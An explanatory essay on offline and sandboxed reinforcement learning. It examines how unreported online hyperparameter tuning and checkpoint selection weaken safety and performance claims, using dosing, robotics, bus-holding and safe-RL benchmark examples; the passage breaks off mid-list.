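# How unreported online tuning undermines claims of offline or sandboxed safety

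## What claims of offline and sandboxed safety assert

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. It acts, gets a score for the result, and adjusts. Mistakes made while learning to treat patients or drive cars can hurt people, so developers use two practices to reduce that risk. In offline reinforcement learning, they train the system entirely on records of decisions others have already made. In sandbox testing, they run the system in an isolated copy of its future setting, where mistakes have no real consequences. Developers of large language models also use sandboxes. For example, they may give a model access to a made-up company's computers and watch what it does.

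Both practices lead to the claim that the system is safe because it stayed away from the real world until it was ready. Sometimes this isn't quite true, because developers try out versions of the system in the environment it was supposed to have avoided, use the results to pick settings or versions, and don't report doing so. How much this matters depends on what the claim means, and it can mean at least three different things.

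### A dosing policy learned from records

Patients in intensive care are often in pain, and the drugs that relieve it can kill them. In *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026) trained a system to suggest hourly doses of opioids and three kinds of sedative. They trained it on the records of 47,144 intensive-care stays, and it never dosed a patient.

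The field's basic vocabulary fits this case well. A *policy* is the rule that turns what the hospital knows about a patient so far (vital signs, laboratory values, pain reports, earlier doses) into the next dose. Each hour brings a *reward*, a number that scores how things are going. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from now on, with later ones counting slightly less:

G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

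Here γ is a discount factor, which Romero-Hernández and Camara set to 0.99. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

The dosing system's rewards are all penalties. Every hour subtracts points in proportion to the patient's reported pain, scaled so that the length of the stay doesn't matter, and one version subtracts a further penalty at the end if the patient dies within 30 days of discharge. Before discounting, the penalty for a whole stay at maximum pain is a tenth of the penalty for a death. Romero-Hernández and Camara also trained a version that ignored death. Patients whose clinicians had dosed more like this pain-only policy died a little more often (a correlation of 0.119), and patients whose clinicians had dosed more like the policy that penalized death died less often (−0.316). The clinicians weren't following either policy, though, and the sickest patients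 get different treatment for reasons that the records only partly capture, as Zhao (2026) points out in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*.

Another approach tracks harm separately from reward, as a *cost*. For example, each hour of dangerously low blood pressure might add one point, and the policy would count as safe only if its average cost per stay remained below a limit. Zhao gives a good reason for the separation: if a forbidden treatment only carries a large negative reward, optimization can still favor it when the gains elsewhere are large enough. Zhao also warns that a limit on average cost may be too weak when a single rare violation is severe.

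A *hyperparameter* is a setting that developers fix before training starts. One hyperparameter in the dosing system, α, sets how much weight training gives to high estimated return relative to imitating the clinicians. If α is very low, the policy just copies the clinicians, and if it is very high, the policy drifts toward doses that hardly any clinician tried, where the estimated return is mostly guesswork. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the model that developers save partway through training. Different hyperparameter settings and checkpoints can easily give one project dozens of candidate policies, from which someone has to choose.

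Romero-Hernández and Camara chose their settings using patient records alone. They used 64% of the stays for training, 16% for comparing settings and 20% for the final analysis, and kept all of each patient's stays in the same group. Their system was therefore offline throughout, including the choice of settings, a step that many projects fail to keep offline.

The ward where the policy will eventually work is its *target environment*. *Online evaluation* means running the policy there, or in a simulator that stands in for it, and observing the result. A simulator is a program that imitates how the environment responds to actions, and it can serve as a sandbox. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a medical simulator called MedGym. Researchers train policies on a fixed dataset, then score them on how they treat simulated patients. This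 puts no real patient at risk, but simulated patients will differ from real ones in some way, a problem that *Accelerating Offline Reinforcement Learning Application in Real-Time Bidding and Recommendation* (2021) calls the "simulation gap".

*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) surveys work in which researchers build a simulator entirely from past data and compare candidates inside it. This still counts as offline because it uses no new data from the ward. It stops being offline once somebody updates the simulator with data from a live deployment and uses it to choose the next version.

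### Three claims in one phrase

Suppose a developer sells an imaginary hospital a dosing policy and describes it as "made safely offline".

The developer could mean that no patient received doses from an untested policy during development. This *exposure claim* concerns the past, and avoiding such exposure is the main ethical reason for working offline in medicine. Zhao writes that most healthcare reinforcement learning is offline because unsafe exploration is unacceptable.

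The hospital may instead hear a *performance claim*, that the number in the sales brochure predicts how the policy will behave on its ward. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a template for documenting such systems, requires developers to state how far their offline evaluations support conclusions about the deployed system. Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that where failure endangers human life, nobody can deploy a system without a reliable estimate of how it will perform, and that existing methods don't supply one. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, developed a steroid-dosing model on one hospital database and checked it on another. This is good practice, but it gives only limited support for a performance claim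 because the second database also contains only what clinicians did.

Another claim, the *procedure claim*, is that the method will work where candidate policies can't be tested online. A second hospital should be able to apply the same method to its own records and get a good policy without trying candidates on its patients. This claim is meaningful only if the method stays the same from one hospital to the next. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, therefore define a method as an algorithm together with a fixed range for each hyperparameter. Under this definition, a developer who picks new ranges for each hospital without reporting it is using a different method each time.

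The procedure claim is harder to meet than it looks. A developer who builds a program to read X-rays can hold back some X-rays with known diagnoses and see which settings do best on them. The dosing records don't allow this, because they show what happened after a clinician gave 4 milligrams but not what would have happened after 6. *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states that offline reinforcement learning has no equivalent of an evaluation dataset. It adds that developers cannot realistically tune the setting that arguably matters most, how closely the new policy must stick to the old one (α in the dosing system), because they would have to know where their evaluation method stops being trustworthy.

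These three claims can fail separately. Suppose the developers check their score on the 20% of stays reserved for the final analysis, dislike it, change α and check again, then report the best score from ten rounds. The best of ten noisy scores is partly due to luck, so the reported score is too high and the performance claim fails. Statisticians have long known this; *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) traces the point to Varma and Simon, who showed that an estimate is optimistic when researchers use it both to tune a classifier and to report how good it is. The other two claims still hold, because no patient was in danger and any hospital with records could do the same.

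Now suppose the developers have an excellent simulator of the ward. They try sixty settings in it, keep the best, test that setting on a fresh batch of simulated patients and report the result. No patients are harmed, and the reported figure is as accurate as the simulator, so two of the claims hold. The procedure claim fails because the second hospital has no simulator. It can't repeat the step that found the good setting, and it may well end up with one of the other fifty-nine.

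The exposure claim can be false on its own, though only in a slightly odd case. Suppose the developers let five candidate policies dose real patients for a week each and keep the best one, which their records-only rule had already ranked first. They then measure that policy on new patients. The measurement is sound, and the records-only rule would have led to the same policy without the trial. But some patients spent a week on policies that the developers later discarded, so it is false to say that the chosen policy was "made safely offline".

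This is why "no patient was ever at risk" is no answer to someone who asks whether the number is right.

### What counts as peeking

*Peeking* means using results from the target environment or the final test to make a development choice, without counting or reporting that use. The word has long been used in classrooms. For example, a revision slide for an artificial intelligence course at the National University of Singapore (2005) warns that training and test sets must be separate, "otherwise peeking occurs". The definition here also covers wards and simulators, not just datasets.

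Developers peek when they base a choice on a test result and don't report that they did. They haven't peeked if they settle everything first, run the final test once, and publish whatever result they get. Revising until the score looks good counts as peeking even if they never compare two versions side by side, because they used the score to decide when to stop.

Peeking is different from contamination, which is training on the test data itself, though people often confuse the two. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, classes choosing among models by their test scores as "selection leakage" and training on copies of test rows as "memorization". *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) reports a case of contamination in which all 753 records in a test, taken from a survey of women's participation in the labour force, appeared in a training corpus with the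 answers attached. In peeking, the answers never enter the training data, but a person or an automated search sees a test score and acts on it. For example, a dosing policy's settings can be chosen by how well they perform on the ward, even if the policy never trained on ward data. A search of the training data for copies of the test will therefore find contamination but miss peeking.

Researchers can tune on test data without meaning to cheat. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, note that textbooks forbid the practice and that on an extreme view it amounts to academic fraud, but they also show how ordinary it is. Benchmark organisers often withhold the official test answers, so researchers tune and report on the same public portion of the data. The official example code for PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, checks the model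 against that portion after every pass through the training data and keeps the best checkpoint. Somebody who runs the example as written and reports the result has tuned on the reported data without any intent to deceive. Fregonara and colleagues want researchers to stop being embarrassed about this and report it, which seems right. Intent matters for blame, but it doesn't change how the tuning affects the reported result.

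Reporting also separates legitimate online testing from peeking. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, propose that researchers state an *online evaluation budget*, the number of policies they may run in the target environment. In the strictest case it is one. Jackson and colleagues instead count episodes, which are complete runs, such as one hospital stay. They give separate names to two procedures: training one policy and deploying it untried, and training several and choosing among them after a stated number of trials. Our imaginary developer could write: "We trained twenty policies, ran three of them under supervision on forty consenting patients each, and kept the best." That would not be peeking, and the hospital could see who was exposed and consider whether it could run the same trial.

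Some claims fail even when the online testing is disclosed. *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains in its appendix that, during training, the researchers ran the current policy in the environment for ten episodes at regular intervals, averaged the scores over five repeats and took the maximum. The published settings imply 5,000 episodes per training run. Because the paper discloses this, it isn't peeking, but a hospital still couldn't test a policy on 5,000 admissions while training it.

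### When the "real world" is a simulator

Most research on offline reinforcement learning takes place outside hospitals and compares methods on benchmarks such as *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), which pairs recorded datasets with simulators of walking robots, a robot arm in a kitchen, and road traffic. Researchers train on the dataset and score the result in the simulator. Fu and colleagues describe this as a compromise, because trials on real systems are hard to standardize and estimates from records alone were too unreliable. In a 2017 advertising competition with an enormous dataset, for example, the estimates were so noisy that the top entries were statistically indistinguishable from the baseline.

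In a benchmark, the simulator is the target environment. A researcher who tries a hundred settings in it harms nobody, because only a simulated robot falls over, so the exposure claim holds trivially. The performance claim can hold as well, because the researcher can run the chosen policy on fresh episodes and report those results. Peeking is therefore harmless for anyone whose goal is a robot that walks in that particular simulator.

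Hardly anyone has that goal. The benchmark result is supposed to help people choose a method when they have records but no safe way to experiment. The hospital's engineer, having read the paper and installed the code, still has to choose a value for α. The researchers found theirs by trying values in the simulator. The engineer can copy a number that suited a walking robot, guess, or try several on patients, which offline learning was meant to avoid. For this user the procedure claim fails, because the published recipe includes a step that requires a simulator. The method might still work on the ward if α happens not to matter much there, but the paper gives no reason to expect it.

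Offline reinforcement learning researchers have criticized their own field's practice of tuning by running each candidate in the environment. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) observes that this is often infeasible and so undermines the main aim of working offline. *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2023) finds that most papers tune this way and calls the practice "against the spirit and formulation of offline RL".

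The hospital might sometimes be able to build its own simulator, but Qin, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *NeoRL*, consider an accurate one unrealistic for many real applications, such as industrial control. They add that anyone who had a cheap simulator with similar dynamics could train the policy in it and would have much less need for an offline method.

Even when benchmarks are used just to rank methods, the ranking is fair only if researchers do equal amounts of online tuning, and Jackson and colleagues report that the amount varies from study to study. Even with equal tuning, the ranking would show which method is best for someone who can try thirty policies, but the hospital may be able to try only one. In D4RL, Fu and colleagues partly address this by setting aside some tasks for tuning and others for the final score. The researcher, somewhat like the engineer, must then apply settings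 chosen on some tasks to different ones.

Information from the target environment can enter development in several ways. Developers try different hyperparameters there and keep the ones that score best, or run a series of checkpoints there and release the best one. They revise a system between runs of the same benchmark, so each version depends on the scores of earlier ones. After a system is deployed, they use complaints, incident reports and usage logs to build the next version, then present that version as having only ever run in a sandbox.

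## Tuning hyperparameters on online results

A typical paper on offline reinforcement learning compares a new training method with several older ones. For each method, the researchers choose hyperparameter values to try, such as three learning rates and four values of α, and train one policy on the recorded data for each of the twelve combinations. They run all twelve policies in the simulator, average each policy's return over many episodes, and print the highest average in the results table. They often don't report the other eleven scores.

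Researchers may call a result offline because training used only recorded data, even if they chose the policy by testing candidates online. If they train twelve policies, each with a different hyperparameter combination, and run them all in the target environment to find the best, the reported score has an online evaluation budget of twelve. A hospital that picks one of those combinations at random should expect the average of the twelve scores, not the highest. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov point out that the budget in such papers equals the number of hyperparameter combinations tried, and that many papers don't state that number.

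Even a reported amount of online tuning can be too low, because it may omit tuning done in earlier work. Liu and colleagues give the example of conservative Q-learning (CQL), a popular method that keeps its return estimates low for actions the records don't support. Its developers built it on online algorithms that already had good settings for the same simulated environments. They then chose one more setting, the step size, by running the trained policies in those environments. The earlier tuning should be counted too, but it's hard to see how anyone could do that now.

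The same thing happens in applied work. Buses on busy routes tend to bunch up, and an operator can hold a bus at a stop to even out the gaps. In *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), researchers trained a holding policy on past bus movements generated by a simulator of a 43-stop loop in Chengdu, China. They stress that the method doesn't need the simulator for training, and that a real bus company would need only its historical records. But they used the simulator for tuning. They tested a grid of 576 combinations of settings for an online version of the method in the simulator, then used the relevant winning values in the offline version. They also tried four values of a setting that only the offline version has, and kept the one with the best simulated return.

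Later in the paper, they acknowledge that they tuned in the stand-in for the real environment, and that a bus company wouldn't want to do this with real buses. They disclose the tuning, so it isn't peeking, but a company with only historical records couldn't repeat it.

### How the ranking depends on the budget

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov wanted to know whether the budget changes which method looks best. They took scores that Qin, Gao and colleagues had released with the NeoRL benchmark and calculated, for each method, the return a user should expect from the best of a given number of randomly picked policies. These are some of their results for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward without falling over:

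| Method | 1 policy | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | All | Policies trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 1794 | 2057 | 2179 | – | – | 2179 | 3 |
| CQL | 1773 | 1954 | 2072 | 2161 | 2391 | 2832 | 30 |
| CRR | 1013 | 1339 | 1477 | 1545 | 1636 | 1668 | 12 |
| BREMEN | 883 | 1148 | 1318 | 1439 | 1691 | 1795 | 12 |

Behaviour cloning, the simplest of these methods, copies the recorded actions and does not use reward. CRR copies mainly the actions it estimates to be good. BREMEN learns a model of the environment from the records and uses it for training.

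When each method is limited to three policies, behaviour cloning beats CQL by about 5%. CQL leads by 30% in the "All" column, which a paper would normally print, but that column compares the best of thirty CQL policies with the best of three behaviour cloning policies. The number of policies also changes the order of CRR and BREMEN, with CRR ahead up to four policies and BREMEN ahead at eight.

Behaviour cloning's lead over CQL at a single policy, 1794 against 1773, is too small to mean much, especially as it rests on only three trained policies. The change in CQL's own expected return is more informative. It rises by 60%, from 1773 to 2832, solely from trying more policies in the simulator, with the same method and data.

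Other environments show similar reversals. On Walker-2d, a two-legged robot, CQL beats a method called PLAS only up to a budget of nine or ten policies. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov also ran their own experiments on energy management, stock trading and industrial control, this time searching equally hard for every method. Behaviour cloning again did well at small budgets. In one example from their conference slides, CQL overtakes behaviour cloning only when the user can try more than eight policies.

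### The expected best of several policies

Such comparisons rely on calculating the return a user should expect if they can try only b policies and will keep the best one. Suppose a researcher draws N combinations of settings at random from a fixed grid, trains a policy with each, and measures the policies' returns in the environment. From worst to best, the returns are V₁ ≤ V₂ ≤ … ≤ V_N.

The best of b policies returns at most v only if all b of them do. If F(v) is the probability that one random policy returns at most v, and the draws are independent, the probability for the best of b is F(v) multiplied by itself b times. The expected best is therefore

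θ_b = ∫ v d[F(v)^b]

Nobody knows F exactly, so Kurenkov and Kolesnikov replace it with the share of the N measured policies that return at most v. If no two returns are equal, that share is i/N at V_i. The best of b draws then equals V_i with probability (i/N)^b − ((i−1)/N)^b, and the integral becomes a sum:

θ_b ≈ Σ V_i · [(i/N)^b − ((i−1)/N)^b], for i from 1 to N

For example, take three policies with returns of 10, 20 and 60. With one try, each has a probability of 1/3, and the expected return is 30. With two tries, the probabilities that the best is 10, 20 or 60 are 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9, which gives 41.1. With three tries they are 1/27, 7/27 and 19/27, which gives 47.8. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra factor of 1/N in front. That would give 10 for a single try, and it doesn't follow from the integral, so it must be a slip.)

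Three tries give less than 60 because the formula allows the same policy to come up more than once. The formula treats the three policies as a sample of what the grid can produce. If the user instead tries the three policies without repeats, the expected best scores after one, two and three tries are 30, 46.7 and 60. The Hopper table looks more like this version, since each method's entry at its full budget equals its final score.

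The formula requires no extra runs, because researchers have already run all N policies to find the best one. They only have to publish a curve instead of its highest point. A user can also use the curve to see how many policies it would take to reach an acceptable return. But the formula assumes that the user picks policies at random. If the user first ranks them with the recorded data, the researchers have to repeat the whole search several times and average the results, which takes much more computation.

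### Four meanings of "offline"

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov's curve shows the effect of a budget, but papers also differ in when they spend it. Jackson and colleagues separate four settings, all of which researchers have called offline reinforcement learning or something close to it. In terms of the hospital, they are:

- *Zero-shot.* The hospital trains one policy on its records, puts it to work and never changes it.
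- *Selection before deployment.* The hospital trains several policies, tries them in a limited number of episodes, and then puts the best one to work.
- *Selection after deployment.* The hospital trains several policies and puts one to work straight away. It switches between them as results come in.
- *Offline-to-online.* The hospital trains one policy on its records, puts it to work, and goes on training it with data from the new patients.

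Only zero-shot deployment matches what most people would understand by "made offline". Jackson and colleagues find that many papers implicitly select before deployment, and that they typically assume enough test episodes to measure each policy accurately. Two papers can therefore both report "offline" scores for quite different products.

They propose a test for selecting policies before deployment that counts every episode. It relies on a *multi-armed bandit*, a problem in which a gambler must decide which of several slot machines with unknown payouts to play next. Here the machines are policies, and each play is one episode.

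The researchers first draw 20 combinations of settings from the method's fixed range, train a policy with each, and record its scores over many episodes. They then use the stored scores to simulate tuning. The simulation draws 8 of the 20 policies at random, and a tuning program tries them one episode at a time. The program tries each policy once, then favors those with a high average so far, with a bonus for those it has tried less often. After every episode, the researchers look up the true average of the policy the program currently rates best. They repeat the simulation 500 times and plot the average result against the number of episodes used.

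Kurenkov and Kolesnikov assume in their formula that one trial of a policy reveals its true return. That is reasonable in a simulator, where they averaged 100 episodes for each of three training runs. But a hospital that tries a policy on one patient learns only how that patient did, which is a noisy estimate of the policy's true return.

Jackson and colleagues applied the test to ten existing methods on nine datasets: three with walking robots, three with a robot hand that handles a pen, two with mazes and one with a kitchen. No method did best on every dataset. The two strongest were ReBRAC, which penalizes actions that differ from the recorded ones, and IQL, which avoids estimating returns for actions that were not recorded. ReBRAC ranked first at one or more budgets on five datasets, and IQL on four.

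Three methods that learn a model of the environment did badly on everything except walking. On the other six datasets, they never ranked above sixth of the ten methods at any budget, and never beat behaviour cloning. Their developers originally tested them only on walking and similar movement tasks, and Jackson and colleagues attribute the failure partly to settings that fit those tasks too closely. This evidence is indirect, since the methods might be poorly suited to mazes and kitchens whatever their settings. But it's what one would expect if years of tuning on walking robots had made the methods work well only on similar tasks.

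### When a little more testing makes the choice worse

Some of the curves dip because, after a few more episodes, the program chooses a worse policy than it would have chosen before. To find out why, Jackson and colleagues examined ReBRAC policies trained for Hopper. They found a group, which they call *distractor policies*, that had mediocre average scores but whose best episodes beat those of consistently better policies.

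A made-up example shows how erratic policies can make a brief online test worse than no test. Suppose six of eight policies score 80 in every episode, while the other two score 100 a quarter of the time and 60 otherwise, for an average of 70. Picking a policy at random gives an expected score of 77.5. If someone instead tests each policy for one episode and picks the highest scorer, there is a 44% chance that at least one erratic policy scores 100 and is chosen, so the expected true score of the choice drops to 75.6. Enough further episodes would show that the erratic policies have lower averages, but a hospital may have to stop testing before then.

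In Jackson and colleagues' simulations, the chance of preferring a distractor grew as the program worked through the untested policies, and the dip was deeper when there were more policies. They conclude that developers should limit the number of candidate policies based on how many episodes they can run. Training fifty policies and testing each once may be worse than training five and testing each ten times.

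Even a quick check in the real environment can do harm. If developers compare candidate policies on a single run each and keep the one that does best, they may replace a reliable policy with an erratic one. In a dosing system that would be a serious mistake, and the lucky run would make it look like a success.

### Leaks that the budget doesn't count

Counting policies or episodes misses any influence the target environment had on which hyperparameter values were tried. Many papers use a different range of hyperparameters for each task. If researchers choose those ranges by looking at earlier results from the same task, the ranges already reflect what worked there. In the example with returns of 10, 20 and 60, a researcher could drop the settings that led to 10 and 20 and then truthfully report an expected return of 60 for a single try. This is why Jackson and colleagues insist that a method's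 ranges stay the same across datasets.

Tuning separately for each task is still common, partly because new papers follow the practice of earlier ones. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) compared a new method with a baseline whose settings differed by environment. It followed the baseline's practice, trying combinations of two settings in each environment and keeping the best. This is fair to both methods, and repeating the experiments with 20 new random seeds guarded against reporting a lucky run. But neither helps a user who has no simulator to tune in. The paper also found that one shared pair of values did about as well as separate pairs. When this is true, separate tuning is unnecessary, and researchers lose little by reporting the shared result.

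Another precaution is to try fewer hyperparameter settings. *Entropy-Regularized Adjoint Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps its search grid as small as possible to avoid overfitting. A small grid makes a lucky high score less likely, but readers still need to know its size and where the scores came from.

A different leak affects methods that learn a model of the environment and train on imagined episodes. These methods need a rule for when an imagined episode ends, such as when the robot falls over, and in principle they should learn it from the records. Jackson and colleagues note that several well-known methods instead copy the rule from the simulator's code. Jackson's team did the same to keep their results comparable, but they call it limiting and unrealistic to assume the rule is known, and they ask others to stop doing so.

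The copied rule can greatly affect a method's score. When *Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Lower Expectile Q-Learning* (2024) replaced it with a learned rule, the method's score fell from 461.8 to 232.6. On datasets with few endings to learn from, it fell from 233.2 to 66.8. About half of the 461.8 therefore depended on information that did not come from the records.

Methods can work without being given a rule for when episodes end. *Regularizing a Model-based Policy Stationary Distribution to Stabilize Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) assumes no such rule and trains a neural network to predict from the data whether an episode has ended, giving extra weight to whichever outcome is rarer. A hospital would have to do something similar, because an episode there ends when the patient leaves intensive care or dies, and no one can give the developers a formula for that.

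An online evaluation budget of one would not reveal this leak, because copying a line of code doesn't require running a single policy.

### Budgets in recent work

In *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Hwang and colleagues (2026) applied the bandit test to a method for guiding simulated robots through mazes where certain spots teleport the robot to a random exit. They trained policies with 60 combinations of settings and simulated the search among them. The chosen policy reached its goal 65% of the time on average after one test episode, 80% after 35 and 84% after 200. Three competing methods, each tuned for the task, had success rates of 53%, 42% and 39%.

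On average, a single arbitrary configuration already beats carefully tuned rivals, as Bae and colleagues conclude. But their 95% interval for a single episode runs from 12% to 88%, so an unlucky user could end up with a far worse policy than any of the three rivals offers. After 35 episodes the lower end rises to 62%, which matters more than the rise in the average to someone who has to guarantee a minimum standard. The test covers only one dataset, and for their main results Bae and colleagues still set two hyperparameters separately for each dataset.

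Other researchers think too little tuning is the bigger danger. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, trained 162,864 policies with ten methods on 114 datasets. Tuning often changed the methods' ranking. For example, IQL overtook an older method, BCQ, on the 49 datasets where they compared tuned policies with runs based on published settings. In 92% of method-dataset pairs, the choice of hyperparameters made more difference than the random seed. Researchers who try two or three settings and repeat each with many seeds are therefore measuring the smaller source of variation.

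Omi and colleagues suggest testing 25 to 50 hyperparameter combinations as a practical compromise when comparing methods. On tasks with continuous movements, scores had mostly levelled off by then, although the ranking of methods was still changing. They test each policy for 100 episodes, so this takes 2,500 to 5,000 episodes in the target environment for each method and dataset, which is feasible in a simulator but unacceptable in an intensive-care unit.

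Omi and colleagues also question whether testing is the scarce resource. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov's budget assumes that training many policies is easy and testing them is hard. Omi and colleagues accept this where deployment is costly or risky, but they point out that some modern policies have billions of parameters, so training may be the bottleneck. The disagreement is more about purpose than facts. A researcher who wants to know what a method can do at its best should tune it thoroughly, but that won't show a hospital what to expect from the few tries it has.

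Omi and colleagues do help the hospital by deriving default settings that transfer reasonably well between datasets, which reduces the need for local tuning. They also released the score and settings of every policy they trained, so anyone can calculate the expected best score from one, three or ten policies. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov had complained that researchers rarely publish such data.

In *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Bozkurt, Xu and colleagues (2026) divide the interaction budget between comparing policies and improving them, since an episode used for comparison can't be used for improvement. They train 16 candidates offline. After each round, a program chooses which policy to train further by forecasting how much it could still improve. Committing to one policy early was risky because policies often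 got worse during this extra training, and a different random seed could change the outcome completely.

Methods in this line of work can use a lot of online interaction. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a smaller budget of 750,000 steps and a larger one. If each step were an hour in intensive care, as in the dosing system, the smaller budget would take about 85 years of patient time. Because the paper reports this number, a hospital can see at once that the method is unsuitable for it.

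### When online testing is affordable

The best defence of online tuning is that many users can do some of it. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov themselves argue that running every policy in the real environment is often infeasible, but that running more than one is often fine.

In the bus route simulation, for example, a system that learned from scratch needed about 40 mornings of unreliable service before it performed well. The researchers propose a much milder approach, which is to rank the candidates using the records, run the best few on the real route, and keep the winner. They checked this in the simulator with five policies. The most regular of the five had a variation of 98 seconds in the gaps between buses, compared with 96 seconds for the best policy of all. A few imperfect mornings seem acceptable for that result, but the company should give each policy more than one morning, or it may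 pick a distractor.

Papers should still report the online tuning budget. The Hopper results show that the best method can depend on whether someone has three tries or thirty, and readers can't correct for a budget they don't know. A useful statement would give the number of policies tried and the number of episodes run for each, explain where the ranges of settings came from, and list anything taken directly from the environment, such as a termination rule.

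Even a complete statement omits how the rejected policies performed, which matters to a hospital. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov warn that their measure is of limited use where mistakes are dangerous, because it considers only the best policy found. In the example with returns of 10, 20 and 60, a user with two tries can expect a return of 41.1 from the better policy. The worse one averages 18.9, and some patients would have received doses chosen by it during the trial.

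## Safety limits in offline reinforcement learning

Tuning online for return can make a method look better than it would be for a user without a simulator, and doing the same for safety can make an unsafe policy appear safe. This is a particular worry in offline safe reinforcement learning, where researchers use recorded data to train policies that maximize reward while keeping harm below a limit.

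The records include a cost as well as a reward for every step, and the aim is to find the policy that solves this problem:

maximize E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T] subject to E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ κ

Here r and c are the reward and cost at each of the T steps in an episode, E is the average over all episodes the policy might produce, and κ is the *cost limit*. Because the limit applies to an average, individual episodes can exceed it. A stricter version of the problem forbids any cost at any step.

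### The DSRL benchmark

Researchers often compare these methods on DSRL, a benchmark that Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. It has 38 tasks in three simulators. In Safety Gymnasium (21 tasks) and Bullet Safety Gym (8 tasks), simulated robots run, circle, push things or press buttons under safety rules. In MetaDrive (9 tasks), a car drives under rules against collisions, leaving the road and speeding.

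Researchers test each method at three limits on cost per episode: 10, 20 and 40 in MetaDrive and Bullet Safety Gym, and 20, 40 and 80 in Safety Gymnasium. For each limit, they use three random seeds and run each policy for 20 episodes. They divide the cost by the limit to get a *normalized cost*, then average over all 180 episodes. A method counts as safe on a task if this average is at most 1, so a "safe" car may still have some collisions.

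The simulator computes costs while the records are being made, and training uses those recorded costs. It computes new ones after every step when researchers run the finished policy. The cost in a results table therefore always comes from online evaluation, even if training was entirely offline. Researchers can also check a candidate policy early very easily, because in DSRL's example code the same software object supplies the recorded data and runs the simulator.

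The records are unusually helpful because they contain a wide mix of cautious and reckless behavior, which a hospital's records are unlikely to have. Liu and colleagues made them by training other safe learning methods online in the same simulators, with carefully tuned settings and changing cost limits. They then thinned out episodes that were too similar.

### How four papers chose their settings

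An engineer who wants to reuse one of these methods needs to know how its developers chose the hyperparameters, cost limit and checkpoint, and whether they used the simulator to do so. Four papers from 2023 to 2025 show how hard this can be to find out, though they are too few to show what is typical.

Liu and colleagues list the main settings for the seven methods they compared in the DSRL paper and point to their code for the rest. They used the same settings on every task for one method, a transformer called CDT. They don't explain how they chose the settings or say which checkpoint they scored.

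Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025) disclose more in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their method subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the policy incurs cost. A bandit algorithm switches between several penalty strengths during training, without running the policy in the environment. They reject the simpler approach of fixing one strength in advance, because choosing it well would typically require online tests. But they chose how many strengths to offer by comparing two, five and ten in the simulator on six benchmark tasks, and adopted five because it gave the best balance of reward and cost. They always use the last checkpoint, a rule that a hospital could follow.

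In *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Koirala, Jiang and colleagues (2024) describe a method that learns which actions look safe in the records, then picks the most rewarding of them. One setting controls how far the policy may stray from the most typical safe actions. They normally set it to 0.25, but relaxed it to 0.6 on seven of the eight Bullet tasks "to enhance performance against baselines", explaining that their method had an advantage on safety cost. They don't describe the test behind this decision, though all the cost comparisons they print come from simulator runs. They used published results for the rival methods, which therefore got no matching adjustment. Their account of the experiments gives no rule for choosing a checkpoint.

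In the fourth paper, *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (2025), Guo, Zheng and colleagues list their settings without saying how they chose the main ones, and give no rule for selecting a checkpoint. They also allow the method to use the environment during training.

| Paper | Hyperparameters | Cost limits | Checkpoint | Simulator used for choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
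| Liu and colleagues | Values listed, selection method unstated | 10, 20, 40 or 20, 40, 80 | Unstated | Unstated |
| Chemingui and colleagues | Number of penalties based on benchmark results | Mainly 5 | Last | Yes |
| Koirala and colleagues | Mostly shared, one relaxed on seven tasks | DSRL's limits, for scoring only | Unstated | Unstated |
| Guo and colleagues | Values listed, selection method mostly unstated | Mainly 10 | Unstated | Allowed in training, actual use unstated |

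These gaps make conflicting results hard to interpret. In the DSRL paper, CDT is safe on four tasks in which robots must obey a speed limit. In the comparison by Guo and colleagues, who used CDT's default settings and a stricter cost limit, it is unsafe on all four. On the task with HalfCheetah, a running robot, its cost was about 37 per episode, compared with under 4 at every cost limit in the DSRL paper. CDT takes the cost limit as an input, so a stricter one should, if anything, have lowered its cost. A reader can't tell whether the cost limit, the settings or the choice of checkpoint made the difference.

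### Testing for safety during training

The method of Guo and colleagues is a hard case because it comes in offline and online versions. It starts with a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic examples, in this case actions like those in the records. This model keeps the new policy close to recorded behavior. At each training step, the method then estimates the policy's cost and decides what to improve:

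- If the cost is well below the limit (at first, under 80% of it), the method improves reward.
- If the cost is well above the limit (at first, over 120%), the method reduces cost.
- In between, it works on both, removing the part of each adjustment that would undo the other.

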